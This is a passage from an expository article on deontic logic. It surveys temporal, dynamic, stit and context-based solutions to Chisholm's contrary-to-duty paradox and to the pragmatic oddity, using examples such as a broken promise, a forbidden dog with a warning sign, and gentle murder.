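For Jones, the three rules first rank the world where he goes and tells highest, so the judgment that he ought to go and tell passes the test. The fact that he does not go removes both worlds where he goes. The best world left is the one where he neither goes nor tells, so the judgment is now that he ought not to tell. The rule that he ought to go still holds, and he is violating it. We cannot combine this rule with the new judgment into "he ought to go without telling", because they are different kinds of statement. Won thus keeps factual detachment as a way to infer a judgment from a rule and a fact, and neither form of detachment creates new rules.

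In 2014 Malte Willer had also proposed a dynamic system, with one kind of "ought" and both forms of detachment. In its simple version, learning that Jones does not go removes the duty to go. Willer repairs this by bringing back the deleted possibilities when evaluating an "ought". Won objects that the repair fails when a duty has exceptions. If Jones ought to go, but ought not to go if he has the flu, and he has the flu, the repaired system no longer lets us conclude that he ought not to go.

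Won does not explain how listeners tell a rule from a judgment, which she leaves to pragmatics. Her treatment of facts also raises Decew's worry again. In her first situation Jones does not go, although he still can, and she agrees that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. But accepting "he does not go" in her system removes every world in which he goes, so the judgment that he ought to tell them no longer passes the test. The system gives the right result only if we accept the sentence after the last train has left. Suppose a colleague knows at noon that the firefighter will stay in bed. She can cite the rule that he ought to go, but in Won's system she cannot also judge that going is the best thing he can do now, even though there is a train at one.

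## Solutions that use time and action

A logic has to represent time to express when a breach is settled. In the late 1960s, Richard Montague and Brian Chellas built some of the first systems that combine time and obligation. Around 1980, Åqvist and Hoepelman, Richmond Thomason, Job van Eck, and Loewer and Belzer worked on such systems. Other logicians tried to solve the problem by distinguishing how things ought to be from what someone ought to do.

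### Histories that share a past

A history is a complete course of events, including the future. Two histories can be identical up to Friday noon and differ afterwards. A history is open at a given moment if it agrees with the actual one up to and including that moment. A statement is settled at a moment if it is true on all the histories open then.

Whatever is settled stays settled, because histories can drop out as time passes but never come back. A statement about the future can be true without being settled. For example, on Monday it may be true that you will not help your friend on Friday, although you still could.

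Loewer and Belzer rank whole histories from better to worse. Something is obligatory at a given moment exactly when it is true on all the best histories still open then. The ranking never changes, but events and people's actions can rule out the best histories, and the obligation is then to bring about one of the best that remain.

An obligation involves two times, the time when it holds and the time it is about. Broersen and colleagues give the example of having an obligation now to be at the dentist's tomorrow. Two systems from 1981, one by Åqvist and Hoepelman and the other by Thomason, distinguish these two times.

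### The promise, day by day

In the promise case, four histories are open on Monday:

1. You help her and do not apologise.
2. You help her and apologise anyway.
3. You do not help her and you apologise.
4. You do not help her and do not apologise.

The first is the best, and the third is better than the fourth. We can then read off the obligations for each day:

| When | Histories still open | What you ought to do |
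|---|---|---|
| Monday, after the promise | All four | Help on Friday and not apologise on Saturday |
| Friday, after you have failed to turn up | 3 and 4 | Apologise on Saturday |
| Saturday, before you meet | 3 and 4 | Apologise |

The duty not to apologise and the duty to apologise are both about Saturday, but the first holds only until you miss the meeting and the second only afterwards. Axiom D excludes conflicts between obligations that hold at the same time, so these two duties don't violate it. If you don't apologise on Saturday, you break a second duty, and a longer timeline could include a third, such as writing to her on Sunday.

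This method works only if there is a best open history at every moment. Loewer and Belzer consider this an excellent reason to accept the limit assumption, which Lewis rejected.

Daniel Rönnedal's system of 2018, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as its main example of a temporal solution, writes the days into the formulas. Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ mean "it is true on Monday", "on Friday" and "on Saturday". The four sentences become:

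1. R₁O(R₂k/⊤): on Monday, you ought to keep your promise on Friday.
2. R₁O(R₃¬a/R₂k): on Monday, given that you keep it on Friday, you ought not to apologise on Saturday.
3. R₁O(R₃a/R₂¬k): on Monday, given that you do not keep it on Friday, you ought to apologise on Saturday.
4. R₂¬k: you do not keep it on Friday.

The first two formulas imply, by deontic detachment, that you have an obligation on Monday not to apologise. The last two do not imply that you have an obligation on Friday to apologise, because a conditional duty that holds on Monday may have lapsed by Friday. For instance, your friend might tell you on Wednesday that she won't want an apology whatever happens. Rönnedal therefore adds the premise that the conditional duty still holds on Friday, R₂O(R₃a/R₂¬k).

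The rest of the argument uses the principles that the best histories on Friday are among the open ones and that all open histories share the same past and present. You break the promise on the actual history, so you break it on all the best ones too. By the conditional duty, you apologise on Saturday on all the best histories, so on Friday you ought to apologise. In general, Rönnedal's system allows factual detachment when the condition is already settled or is not about the future, and this is his answer to van Eck's dilemma.

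Thomason suggested that a logic with time doesn't need a special operator for conditional obligation. We could write O₁ for what is obligatory on Monday and O₂ for what is obligatory on Friday, and use the material conditional: O₁k, O₁(k → ¬a), ¬k → O₂a and ¬k. These formulas are consistent. But Loewer and Belzer point out that the two conditional duties have different forms, and that k alone implies ¬k → O₂a, so anyone who keeps a promise makes the rule about apologies trivially true. The formulas also don't explain why an obligation that holds on Monday is replaced by its opposite on Friday. With a ranking of histories, the explanation is that the best ones are no longer open by Friday.

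### What is settled becomes obligatory

If only open histories count, whatever is settled is true on all the best ones and is therefore obligatory. On Friday evening it is settled that you did not help, so it is obligatory that you did not help. Loewer and Belzer discuss the far more disturbing result that it now ought to be the case that Hitler murdered millions of Jews. They reply that it does not follow that this was already obligatory when people could still have prevented it, and that we can accept the formula and still blame him.

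Loewer and Belzer take from Thomason a distinction between contexts of deliberation and contexts of judgment. Someone deciding what to do only needs to consider what is still possible, while someone judging what happened considers what was possible at an earlier moment. Loewer and Belzer's operator for earlier obligations expresses such judgments in terms of the best histories that were open a given number of moments ago. On Friday evening, we can then say that you ought to have helped, given what was possible on Monday, and that you ought to apologise, given what is possible now.

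### When telling comes before going

The timeline works for the apology because the apology comes after the breach. In Chisholm's example, though, Jones has to tell his neighbours before he leaves to help them. If he can phone only at noon and has to leave at two, it becomes settled that he will stay at home only after it is too late to decide whether to call.

Loewer and Belzer intend this result, because they do not want what someone will do later to determine what she ought to do now. Suppose that Arabella will not call her grandmother but still could, and that visiting without calling would be worse than not visiting. It would be wrong to conclude that she ought not to buy a ticket, since she ought to buy it and call.

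The argument is less convincing when the later failure is the serious one. If Jones phones at noon and then stays in bed, his only violation comes at two. A defender can reasonably add that at two Jones ought to phone again, if he can, and tell his neighbours not to wait, but this is a new duty, and Chisholm's sentence was about the first call.

### The dog and the warning sign

The rules about the dog (d) and the warning sign (s) leave no time between the breach and the duty that depends on it. The Internet Encyclopedia proves that they are inconsistent in Rönnedal's logic, and the proof goes roughly as follows:

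1. O¬d (premise: there ought to be no dog)
2. O(¬s/¬d) (premise: given no dog, there ought to be no sign)
3. O(s/d) (premise: given a dog, there ought to be a sign)
4. d (premise: there is a dog)
5. O(¬d → ¬s) (from 2)
6. O(d → s) (from 3)
7. O¬s (from 1 and 5)
8. Os (from 4 and 6, because d is about the present and is therefore true on every open history)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, but lines 1 and 4 are already incompatible in this logic, even without the sign. If there is a dog now, there is a dog now on every open history, including the best ones, so it cannot be obligatory that there is no dog now. More generally, nobody can violate an obligation about the present, because the obligation lapses as soon as the facts conflict with it.

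Adding a time to each formula doesn't help if every formula gets the same time. Using different times would change the regulations, which do not say that if there is no dog on Friday, there ought to be no sign on Saturday.

A defender could say that "there ought to be no dog" is a judgment from before the dog arrived, while "there ought to be a sign" is advice for now. This removes the contradiction, but a resident who reads the regulations today will think they still prohibit his dog.

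Another reply is that the prohibition is about the near future. Suppose it takes an hour to find the dog a new home and a minute to put up a sign. On the best open histories, there is a sign for most of the next hour, and afterwards there is neither a dog nor a sign. This is good advice and involves no contradiction. However, it depends on the dog taking longer to remove than the sign takes to put up. If the owner could do either in a minute, the logic yields only an obligation to remove the dog, and no guidance about the sign for an owner who is going to keep the dog.

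The defender could also change the definition so that open histories must agree only before the present moment, not during it. The dog's presence is then not settled, so line 8 no longer follows and the rules are consistent. But line 7 still follows, so there ought to be no warning sign at a house with a dog.

### Actions that lead to a violation

The Dutch computer scientist John-Jules Meyer proposed in 1988 that deontic logic should be about actions. He used dynamic logic, which computer scientists had developed to reason about programs. If α is an action, [α]A means that A holds after every way of performing α. He added Anderson's idea of a constant for wrongdoing, V, which is true in states where there is a violation. Obligation, permission and prohibition then have simple definitions:

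- α is forbidden, Fα, if [α]V: every way of doing α leads to a violation.
- α is permitted, Pα, if it is not forbidden: some way of doing α leads to a state without a violation.
- α is obligatory, Oα, if not doing α is forbidden: [∼α]V, where ∼α means not doing α.

If k and a now stand for the acts of keeping the promise and apologising, the first three sentences of the promise case become:

1. Ok: you ought to keep your promise.
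2. [k]O∼a: after you keep it, you ought not to apologise.
3. [∼k]Oa: after you fail to keep it, you ought to apologise.

They are consistent, because the duty to apologise and the duty not to apologise hold in different states. They also imply that you ought to keep the promise and then not apologise, and that if you break it, you are in a state of violation and ought to apologise.

The logic cannot express the fourth sentence, that you do not keep your promise. Meyer (2019) acknowledges in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* that dynamic logic describes what would be the case if someone performed an action, not whether anyone performs it. In 1988 he suggested adding a predicate, DONE, for actions that someone has performed. The Internet Encyclopedia shows that DONE(∼k) then yields Oa, and that Ok and Oa together yield an obligation both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it. The combined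 obligation follows only if Ok still holds when DONE(∼k) does. A defender could reply that the first sentence describes the state before the breach and the fourth the state after it.

### Anglberger's proof and Meyer's reply

In *Dynamic deontic logic and its paradoxes* (2008), Albert Anglberger argued that in Meyer's logic, after you do something forbidden, everything is forbidden. If we also add a counterpart of axiom D, by which nobody ought both to do and not to do the same thing, no possible action is forbidden. The proof uses actions joined by &, which someone performs together, and actions joined by a semicolon, which someone performs one after the other:

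1. If α is forbidden, then α & β is forbidden for any β.
2. Doing α and then β is the same action as doing α while not doing "α and then something other than β".
3. So if α is forbidden, α;β is forbidden (from 1 and 2).
4. So if α is forbidden, β is forbidden after α, because α;β leads to a violation exactly when β leads to a violation after α.
5. β can be any action, so after a forbidden α, both β and ∼β are forbidden.
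6. If ∼β is forbidden, β is obligatory, and if β is forbidden, ∼β is obligatory. So after a forbidden α, β and ∼β are both obligatory.
7. By the added axiom, this is impossible in any state.
8. So if α is forbidden, there is no state after α, which means that nobody can perform α.

The first six steps do not depend on the added axiom and already lead to absurd results. Not keeping your promise is forbidden, so by these steps, once you break it, you ought to apologise, ought not to apologise and ought to burn down your friend's house. [∼k]Oa also follows from Ok, so the rule about apologies is again trivial.

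Meyer replies that the proof assumes a simpler logic than his. In his theory of actions, "doing α" covers every course of events that begins with α, including those that continue with β. But to evaluate [α]V we look for a violation immediately after α, whereas to evaluate [α;β]V we look after β. We therefore cannot always replace a description of an action with an equivalent one, as the third step does. Whether α;β is forbidden depends on whether β removes the violation that α caused.

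This reply allows for reparation, since apologising might remove a violation, but it also makes the logic harder to use. In ordinary dynamic logic, if A holds after α and after β, then A holds after a choice between them. In Meyer's logic this can fail. For example, a clock moves forward by one unit whether or not you raise your hand, but "raise your hand or don't" counts as taking no step, so the clock has not moved afterwards. Meyer reports that later work often avoids these difficulties by allowing "not doing" only for simple actions.

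Ron van der Meyden's objection does not depend on how the logic treats "not doing". He proved that α;β (doing α and then β) is permitted whenever there is a way of doing α after which β is permitted. If there is a way of shooting the president after which you may remain silent, then you may shoot the president and then remain silent. In *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics*, Anglberger considers van der Meyden's result more important than his own, because the proof needs only Meyer's definition of "forbidden" and some basic principles.

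The objection is especially serious for reparational obligations. If apologising removes the violation, no violation remains afterwards, so it is permitted to break your promise and then apologise. If apologising does not remove the violation, it leads to V and is therefore forbidden. Van der Meyden's own logic avoids this by permitting a sequence of actions only if every step in it is permitted.

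### More than one violation

Much of the trouble comes from having only one constant for violations. A state with one violation is then no better than a state with two. Meyer and his colleagues therefore introduced a separate constant for each norm. We can apply this to the dog and the warning sign by treating them as matters of what the owner does:

- Keeping a dog leads to V₁.
- Keeping a dog without putting up a sign also leads to V₂.
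- Putting up a sign without keeping a dog leads to V₃.

An owner with a dog and a sign violates one norm, and an owner with a dog and no sign violates two. The rules are consistent, and it doesn't matter whether the dog arrives before the sign. The same analysis applies to gentle murder.

Meyer distinguishes forward, parallel and backward versions of Chisholm's story and reports that his logic can represent all three if it has several constants. In the backward version, phoning and then staying at home could count as a violation for raising false hopes, in addition to the one for not helping. At noon, Jones can work out that phoning would add a second violation if he is going to stay in bed, but he has to know his own plans to draw any advice from this. The temporal logics do not represent the second violation.

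Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa (1994) also compared the states before and after an action. An action is a deterioration if it creates a violation in a state that had none, and an improvement if it removes a violation. Breaking a promise is a deterioration, and apologising is an improvement if it makes up for the breach. An action that leaves an earlier violation as it was is neither, so it no longer counts as forbidden merely because that violation remains.

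Anglberger suggests ranking violations by severity, so that a violation of degree three is also one of degrees two and one. An action is forbidden if it may lead to a violation, one can refrain from it, and refraining may have a better result than any way of doing it. His example is a pilot whose aeroplane is bound to crash. Crash-landing may save some passengers and doing nothing will save none, so only doing nothing is forbidden. In the promise example, suppose that breaking the promise is a violation of degree one if one apologises and of degree two if one does not. After the breach, not apologising is forbidden but apologising is not. This is close to Hansson's approach, with degrees of violation instead of a ranking of worlds. Anglberger leaves open whether the definition leads to new paradoxes.

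### Circumstances, actions and agents

Héctor-Neri Castañeda argued that even the simplest logic of obligation needs two kinds of sentences, one for circumstances and one for the actions that someone ought to perform. In "if you do not keep your promise, you ought to apologise", the first part describes a circumstance and the second an action. Since you do not keep your promise, it follows that you ought to apologise. But "you ought to keep your promise" and "if you keep it, you ought not to apologise" do not together imply that you ought not to apologise, because keeping the promise is an action in the first sentence and a circumstance in the second.

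Castañeda thus allows factual detachment and blocks deontic detachment, without using time or a ranking. But this means that before Friday he can't infer that you ought not to apologise on Saturday, which seemed a reasonable conclusion while you could still help.

Stit logics, named after "seeing to it that", identify an action by who performs it and what it achieves. Meyer's logic has names for actions, whereas a stit logic has formulas such as "you see to it that your friend gets help". It can express the fourth sentence directly, as "you do not see to it that you keep your promise".

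Paul Bartha (1993) combined stit logic with settledness and a constant for wrongdoing. In his system, you are obliged to see to it that A if it is settled that there is wrongdoing unless you do, and the four sentences about the promise are consistent. According to Broersen and colleagues, John Horty (2001) instead used a ranking by how ideal things are, which brings stit logic closer to Loewer and Belzer's work. Both versions apply obligation to agents' choices, so both need an agent.

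### The warning light in the car

Rönnedal's example of the car doors has no obvious agent. You are about to get into your car. The following statements are true:

1. The doors ought to be closed when you are in the car.
2. If they are closed, no warning light ought to appear on the instrument panel.
3. If they are not closed, a warning light ought to appear as soon as possible afterwards.
4. The doors are not closed.

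The temporal logics can solve this in the same way as the promise. Before you get in, no warning light ought to appear, but once it is settled that the doors are open, one ought to appear. This works because the light comes on slightly after the doors open. If it had to be on at the same moment as the doors were open, the rules would be inconsistent for the same reason as the rules about the dog.

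The third sentence is a problem for Meyer's logic and Bartha's because it doesn't require anyone to do anything. A defender could treat the car's warning system as the agent and say that it ought to see to it that the light appears. The Internet Encyclopedia questions whether this means the same thing as the original sentence, and whether a warning system can have obligations. The defender could name the manufacturer instead, but the manufacturer's duty was to build a car whose light works, and it had that duty long before anyone left a door open.

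A defender could also deny that there are any obligations without agents. But we seem to understand that a light ought to come on, or that there ought to be no dog, even if the dog wandered in by itself. Meyer himself does not deny such obligations. In 1996 he, d'Altan and Wieringa argued that statements about what ought to be the case cannot be reduced to statements about what someone ought to do, and combined a logic for each in a single system. They used SDL for what ought to be the case, so the sentences about the warning light lead to Chisholm's contradiction again.

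## The pragmatic oddity

A logic can avoid Chisholm's contradiction and still give absurd advice. The promise case shows this even without the sentence about what to do if you keep the promise:

1. Ok (premise: you ought to keep your promise)
2. ¬k → Oa (premise: if you do not keep it, you ought to apologise)
3. ¬k (premise: you do not keep it)
4. Oa (from 2 and 3)
5. O(k ∧ a) (from 1 and 4)

Line 5 means that you ought both to keep your promise and to apologise for breaking it, which is the pragmatic oddity. The last step uses a rule, often called aggregation, by which Oφ and Oψ yield O(φ ∧ ψ). The rule holds in SDL because if you keep the promise in every ideal world and apologise in every ideal world, you do both in every ideal world.

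The three premises are consistent. All of them are true in an actual world where you break the promise, if the single ideal world is one where you keep it and apologise anyway. Proving consistency therefore does not reveal the oddity. Dropping axiom D does not remove it either, because the derivation never uses the axiom. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Castañeda's logic and several solutions based on counterfactuals have the same problem.

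The premises are consistent only because the formulas do not express how k and a are connected. In an example that Repplinger presents from Prakken and Sergot's 1996 paper, Woody and Mia ought not to meet, but if they meet, they ought to embrace, and they do meet. It follows by the same steps that they ought to embrace without meeting. If we add that nobody can embrace without meeting, and that only what is possible can be obligatory, the sentences become inconsistent. The same happens in the promise case if a means "you apologise for breaking your promise" and we add that you cannot do this if you kept the promise.

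### Is the conclusion true but misleading?

One way to accept the conclusion, as the word "pragmatic" suggests, is to say that its oddity comes from what it conveys beyond its literal meaning. "You ought to keep your promise and you ought to apologise" might be true, and sound strange only because we expect someone who lists two duties to mean that you can fulfil both. A speaker could correct this impression by adding "though of course you can't do both".

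This is a reasonable defence of Ok ∧ Oa, but the oddity is O(k ∧ a), a single obligation to do both. Adding that you can't do both does not make it easier to accept. In SDL, O(k ∧ a) implies that in every ideal world you keep your promise and apologise for breaking it, which seems false and not just misleading. Anyone who thinks that you ought not to apologise if you keep your promise must also reject O(k ∧ a), because O(k → ¬a) is equivalent to O¬(k ∧ a).

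### Which step to give up

The logics of Hansson and Lewis have no factual detachment, so they block line 4 and avoid the oddity, but they also never yield an unconditional duty to apologise.

One could also say that the duty to keep the promise lapses when you break it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires any obligation derived from a rule to be consistent with the facts. In its version of Chisholm's story, a manager ought to review the budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval, and if she does not, she ought not to submit it. Once it is a fact that she does not review the budget, the logic no longer yields a duty to review it, so that duty cannot be combined with the duty not to submit it.

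The objection is that if the duty no longer exists, there is nothing left to apologise for. A defender of a logic with time can reply that you apologise on Saturday for having failed on Friday, but this does not help with a breach that is still going on, such as keeping a forbidden dog.

Even where adding time to the logic helps, we need to know which duties lapse after a violation. Prakken and Sergot imagine someone who ought to go to a neighbour's birthday party and, some time later, ought to pay his taxes. If he misses the party, the futures that were best are no longer open to him, and others become the best. He should still pay his taxes in all of these, because missing the party does not cancel that duty. Prakken and Sergot argue that the usual temporal logics do not address this problem.

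A third option is to give up the rule for joining obligations. Each obligation could come from a separate norm with its own set of ideal worlds. You keep the promise in one set and apologise in the other, and no world has to be in both. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2022) discuss this approach in *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* and reply that we should keep some restricted form of joining, because it seems right in several examples without contrary-to-duty obligations.

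We need to be able to combine obligations. Suppose a shop ought to repair a faulty washing machine or refund the price, and ought not to make any payments because a court has frozen its accounts. The shop ought therefore to repair the machine, but this follows only from the two obligations taken together.

### Obligations that belong to a context

Prakken and Sergot keep both duties and the joining rule, but they allow joining only within a single context. In their 1996 system, O(B/A) means that B is obligatory from the point of view of context A. For each context, a function picks out the best alternatives to the actual world as assessed from that context, and B must be true in all those picked out for A. The duty to keep the promise belongs to the context ⊤, in which nothing is assumed.

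We can write the rule about apologies as ¬k ⇒ O(a/¬k), where k means that you keep your promise, a means that you apologise, and ⇒ is a conditional that allows factual detachment. If you break your promise, you can infer O(a/¬k), but not Oa. The obligation to apologise applies to you because of what you did, but it remains relative to the context in which you broke the promise. Since Ok and O(a/¬k) belong to different contexts, we cannot combine them into a single obligation to keep the promise and apologise.

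This also works when one breach follows another. Repplinger gives the example of children who ought not to cycle on the street. If they do, they ought to cycle on the left, and if they don't cycle on the left, they ought to cycle on the extreme right. For children who cycle in the middle, each of the three duties holds in its own context. If we could combine these duties, it would follow that the children ought to stay off the street and also cycle on both its left and its extreme right.

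In their 1997 paper, Prakken and Sergot instead use Hansson's kind of ranking and allow factual detachment only once it is settled that you broke the promise. Oa then follows, but Ok is now false because you can no longer keep the promise, so the two never hold together.

In the example of the dog and the warning sign, Prakken and Sergot give the two conditional rules different forms. They read "if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign" as a primary obligation that depends on the mere fact that there is no dog, so they write it as ¬d ⇒ O¬s. They write the rule "if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign" as O(s/d). For a resident with a dog, it follows that there ought to be no dog and that, given the dog, there ought to be a sign. It does not follow that there ought to be a sign and no dog. Nor does it follow that there ought to be no sign, so the resident has to pay a fine for the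 dog but not for the sign.

This fails Carmo and Jones's test that the two conditional rules should have the same form. Prakken and Sergot think the forms should differ, because only one of the rules is about what to do after a breach.

### Why a breach is not an exception

A duty still applies after it has been breached, so a breach is not just an exceptional situation in which a different rule applies. Under the cottage regulations, for example, an inland owner with a white fence still has to pay the fine for having a fence. Prakken and Sergot add that when two duties compete, you have to decide which matters more, but a murderer does not have to weigh his duty not to murder against his duty to murder gently. Both apply to him, and a court can punish him for the murder however gentle it was.

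This is why they reject even a defeasible form of factual detachment for contrary-to-duty obligations. If the murder gave Smith a default duty to murder gently, with no context attached, that duty would conflict with his duty not to murder, and we would have to decide which prevails.

We can still weigh reasons within a context. Suppose you ought not to mention a friend's personal problem in front of him, but you do. There may be reasons to apologise and reasons to let the matter rest. If the reasons to apologise are stronger, you ought to apologise, given that you mentioned the problem. This does not affect your duty not to mention it.

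### Which duties carry over

The contexts cannot be entirely separate. Someone who has broken a promise ought to apologise, and still ought to pay his taxes, so he ought to do both. To derive this, the duty to pay taxes has to hold in the context of the broken promise. The 1996 system therefore carries a primary duty over into a context under two conditions:

1. It is still possible to fulfil the duty in that context.
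2. Violating the duty does not automatically put you in that context.

Condition 1 prevents the duty to keep the promise from carrying over into the context in which you break it. Condition 2 is needed for the case of gentle murder. A ban on murder implies a ban on murdering gently, and a murderer can comply with the second ban by murdering violently. Under condition 1 alone, he would therefore have a duty not to murder gently, which contradicts the duty to murder gently if he murders. Condition 2 prevents the ban on murdering gently from carrying over, because anyone who violates that ban is a murderer.

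In 1997, Prakken and Sergot showed that these conditions are still too weak. Suppose you have a duty to keep your promise and a duty to pay your taxes, and the context is that you do exactly one of the two. You can fulfil either duty in this context, and violating one does not guarantee that you are in it, because you could violate both. Both duties therefore carry over. Since they now belong to the same context, we can join them into a duty to do both, which is impossible there. Prakken and Sergot proved that no logic of the Hansson and Lewis type can accept the principle and still allow logically independent obligations.

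One proposal is to rank worlds only by the duties that the rules state explicitly, ignoring duties that merely follow from them. A world where you keep the promise but don't pay your taxes is then incomparable to one where you pay your taxes but break the promise. Given that you do exactly one, you may do either. Given that you break the promise, you still ought to pay your taxes.

The disadvantage is that the logic becomes sensitive to wording. "There ought to be no dog" and "if there is a dog, it ought to be a poodle" are consistent. Adding the explicit rule "there ought to be no poodle" makes them inconsistent, assuming that it is possible to have a dog of another breed, even though this rule already followed from the ban on dogs. Prakken and Sergot accept this result because a rule for people who violate one norm should still respect the other norms. The result is plausible if the authorities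 had a special reason to ban poodles, but less so if they were only being thorough.

### Joining only independent duties

If it matters which rules someone has stated, a logic could start from the rules instead of from possible worlds. Parent and van der Torre (2017) take this approach in *The pragmatic oddity in a norm-based semantics*, as does input/output logic. They argue that primary and secondary obligations should not be joined because they are different kinds of obligation, and on this basis they develop two logics that treat conflicts between norms differently. Carmo and Jones also avoid the oddity by distinguishing two kinds of obligation, which they call ideal and actual.

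If we never joined a primary obligation with a secondary one, we could not conclude that if you have broken a promise, you ought to apologise and pay your taxes. In *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, Governatori and Rotolo use a more precise test, which allows a joint obligation only if each duty is independent of the violation of the others. The duty to apologise depends on your violating the duty to keep your promise, so we cannot join these two. It does not depend on whether you pay your taxes, so we can join it with the duty to pay them.

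The test is how a duty arises, not what it requires. Suppose you were also rude to your friend on Thursday, so that you ought to apologise on Saturday whether or not you help her on Friday. It is then no longer odd to say that you ought to keep your promise and apologise, because the duty to apologise does not depend on your breaking the promise.

Governatori and Rotolo built the test into the proof theory of defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule can defeat a conclusion that another rule supports. Their 2022 paper with Colombo Tosatto replaces this with a bottom-up method. Governatori and colleagues also require the treatment to be computationally feasible and hold that reasoning about contrary-to-duty obligations must be non-monotonic.

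Prakken and Sergot criticised non-monotonic solutions in which the duty that follows a breach defeats the primary duty. Their criticism doesn't apply to the solution of Governatori and colleagues, which keeps both duties in force, so the violation remains. Governatori and colleagues don't find it odd that both duties hold at the same time. They object only to joining them into one duty. Prakken and Sergot's own proposal about explicit rules is also non-monotonic, since adding a rule can remove a conclusion.

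According to *Avoiding pragmatic oddity*, a later version of the 2022 paper, the joint obligation is odd because nobody could comply with it. This is true in the promise example if the apology has to be for breaking the promise, but not in the dog example, since a resident without a dog can put up a warning sign. The joint obligation is odd in the dog example because a resident without a dog ought not to have a sign. If he gets rid of his dog, he no longer has a duty to have a sign and has to take it down. The independence test still gives the right answer, because he had a duty to put up the sign only while he was violating the ban on dogs.

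## Ideal and actual obligations in Carmo and Jones

When a resident keeps a forbidden dog, there ought to be no dog and there ought to be a warning sign. José Carmo and Andrew Jones accept both statements but treat the first as an ideal obligation and the second as an actual one. Jones and Ingmar Pörn had worked on a simpler division more than ten years earlier.

### Ideal and sub-ideal worlds

In SDL, obligations depend only on what is true in ideal worlds. Jones and Pörn (1985), in *Ideality, sub-ideality and deontic logic*, gave each world a second set of alternatives, its sub-ideal versions, in which something has gone wrong. On their definition, it ought to be that p if p is true in all the ideal versions and false in at least one sub-ideal version. In SDL it is obligatory that it either rains or does not rain, because this is true in every ideal world. Their definition excludes such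 duties, since nobody could fail to fulfil them.

The definition does not prevent the pragmatic oddity. As in SDL, the duty to keep your promise and the duty to apologise for breaking it combine into a duty to do both. The requirement about sub-ideal versions does not block this, because in some sub-ideal version you break the promise and so do not do both. *Models of the Chisholm set* (Kjos-Hanssen 2016), a term paper written in 1996 with Jones as adviser, discusses the oddity.

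The two duties combine because both depend on the same set of ideal versions of the world. Carmo and Jones instead evaluate each duty in a different set of worlds.

### Two sets of open worlds

Carmo and Jones published their logic in 1997 and expanded it in their 2002 handbook chapter. Gabbay and Schlechta (2010) restate the 2002 version compactly. Each world has two sets of alternatives:

- A world is potentially open if it could still come about, whatever the agents have decided.
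- A world is actually open if it could still come about given, among other things, what the agents have decided to do.

Every actually open world is also potentially open. A statement is actually fixed if it is true in all actually open worlds. It is potentially fixed, or roughly "settled", if it is true in all potentially open worlds. The real course of events is always potentially open but need not be actually open, so someone who has decided to break a promise may still end up keeping it.

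The logic also contains a function, ob, that assigns to each context the propositions obligatory in it. A context is simply a set of worlds. The function is a basic part of the model, and Carmo and Jones do not derive it from a ranking. There are three obligation operators:

- OᵢB, "ideally, it ought to be that B", is true if B is obligatory in the context of all potentially open worlds and false in at least one of them.
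- OₐB, "actually, it ought to be that B", is true if B is obligatory in the context of all actually open worlds and false in at least one of them.
- O(B/A) is true if A and B can be true together, and B is obligatory in every context that consists of A-worlds and includes at least one B-world.

The condition for O(B/A) is much stronger than Hansson's. B has to stay obligatory however much we add to A, as long as B is still possible. This helps with Prakken and Sergot's example of the killer, because the duty not to offer cigarettes persists when someone kills. But it allows no exceptions. Suppose you can keep your promise only by driving past an injured stranger. If O(k/⊤) is true, keeping the promise is still obligatory when you must either drive past or break it.

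### The promise case

Both kinds of detachment hold in a restricted form. Factual detachment lets us infer OₐB from O(B/A) if A is actually fixed and B and ¬B are both actually open. When A is actually fixed, the actually open worlds form a context of A-worlds. If B is true in one of them, O(B/A) makes B obligatory in that context. The same rule holds for ideal obligations if we replace "actually" with "potentially" throughout.

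Deontic detachment takes two steps. If A ∧ B and A ∧ ¬B are both potentially open, O(B/A) yields Oᵢ(A → B). Oᵢ(A → B) and OᵢA together then yield Oᵢ(A ∧ B). A parallel rule again holds for actual obligations.

In the promise case, suppose you have decided not to help your friend, but you still could, and you could then apologise or not. If you stick to your decision, you can also still choose whether to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conclusions that follow from these assumptions, and the steps are:

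1. O(k/⊤) (premise: you ought to keep your promise)
2. O(¬a/k) (premise: given that you keep it, you ought not to apologise)
3. O(a/¬k) (premise: given that you do not keep it, you ought to apologise)
4. ¬k is actually fixed (from your decision)
5. Oᵢk (from 1, by factual detachment)
6. Oᵢ(k → ¬a) (from 2)
7. Oᵢ(k ∧ ¬a) (from 5 and 6)
8. Oₐa (from 3 and 4, by factual detachment)

Your ideal obligation is to keep your promise and not apologise, but your actual obligation is to apologise. These conclusions do not contradict each other because they concern different contexts. The pragmatic oddity does not arise either, because ¬k is true in all actually open worlds, so Oₐk is false and cannot be combined with Oₐa.

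On Saturday, after you have failed to turn up, ¬k is potentially fixed as well. Oᵢk is then false, and Oᵢa is true. But O(k/⊤) stays true, because its truth depends only on ob and not on which options are open, so the logic can still represent the violation. Gabbay and Schlechta prefer to define a violation as the failure to fulfil a duty that held at an earlier point, when you could have fulfilled it.

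Forrester's case also becomes less paradoxical. If Smith has decided to murder Jones but not how, he actually ought to murder him gently. It does not follow that he actually ought to murder him, because the murder is actually fixed and nothing actually fixed can be an actual obligation.

Because the operators do not mention time, the logic also applies to the dog and the sign. Kjos-Hanssen distinguishes three cases, which give the following results for the rules about the dog:

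| Situation | Ideal obligation | Actual obligation |
|---|---|---|
| There is a dog, but nothing about keeping it is fixed | No dog and no sign | No dog and no sign |
| The owner has decided to keep it but could give it away | No dog and no sign | A sign |
| Nobody can remove the dog | A sign | A sign |

### The conditions on ob

The logic's laws depend on what we assume about ob. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, collects the conditions that Carmo and Jones have used:

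| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| 5(a) | The impossible is never obligatory. |
| 5(b) | Whether something is obligatory in a context depends only on where it is true within that context. |
| 5(c), strong form | If two things are obligatory in a context, so is their combination. |
| 5(c), weak form | The same, but only if the two can be true together in that context. |
| 5(d) | If Y is obligatory in context X, "if X, then Y" is obligatory in every wider context. |
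| 5(e) | What is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in every narrower context where it is still possible. |
| 5(f) | What is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the context that combines them. |
| 5(g) | If Y is obligatory given X, Z is obligatory given Y, and all three can be true together, then Y and Z are jointly obligatory given X. |

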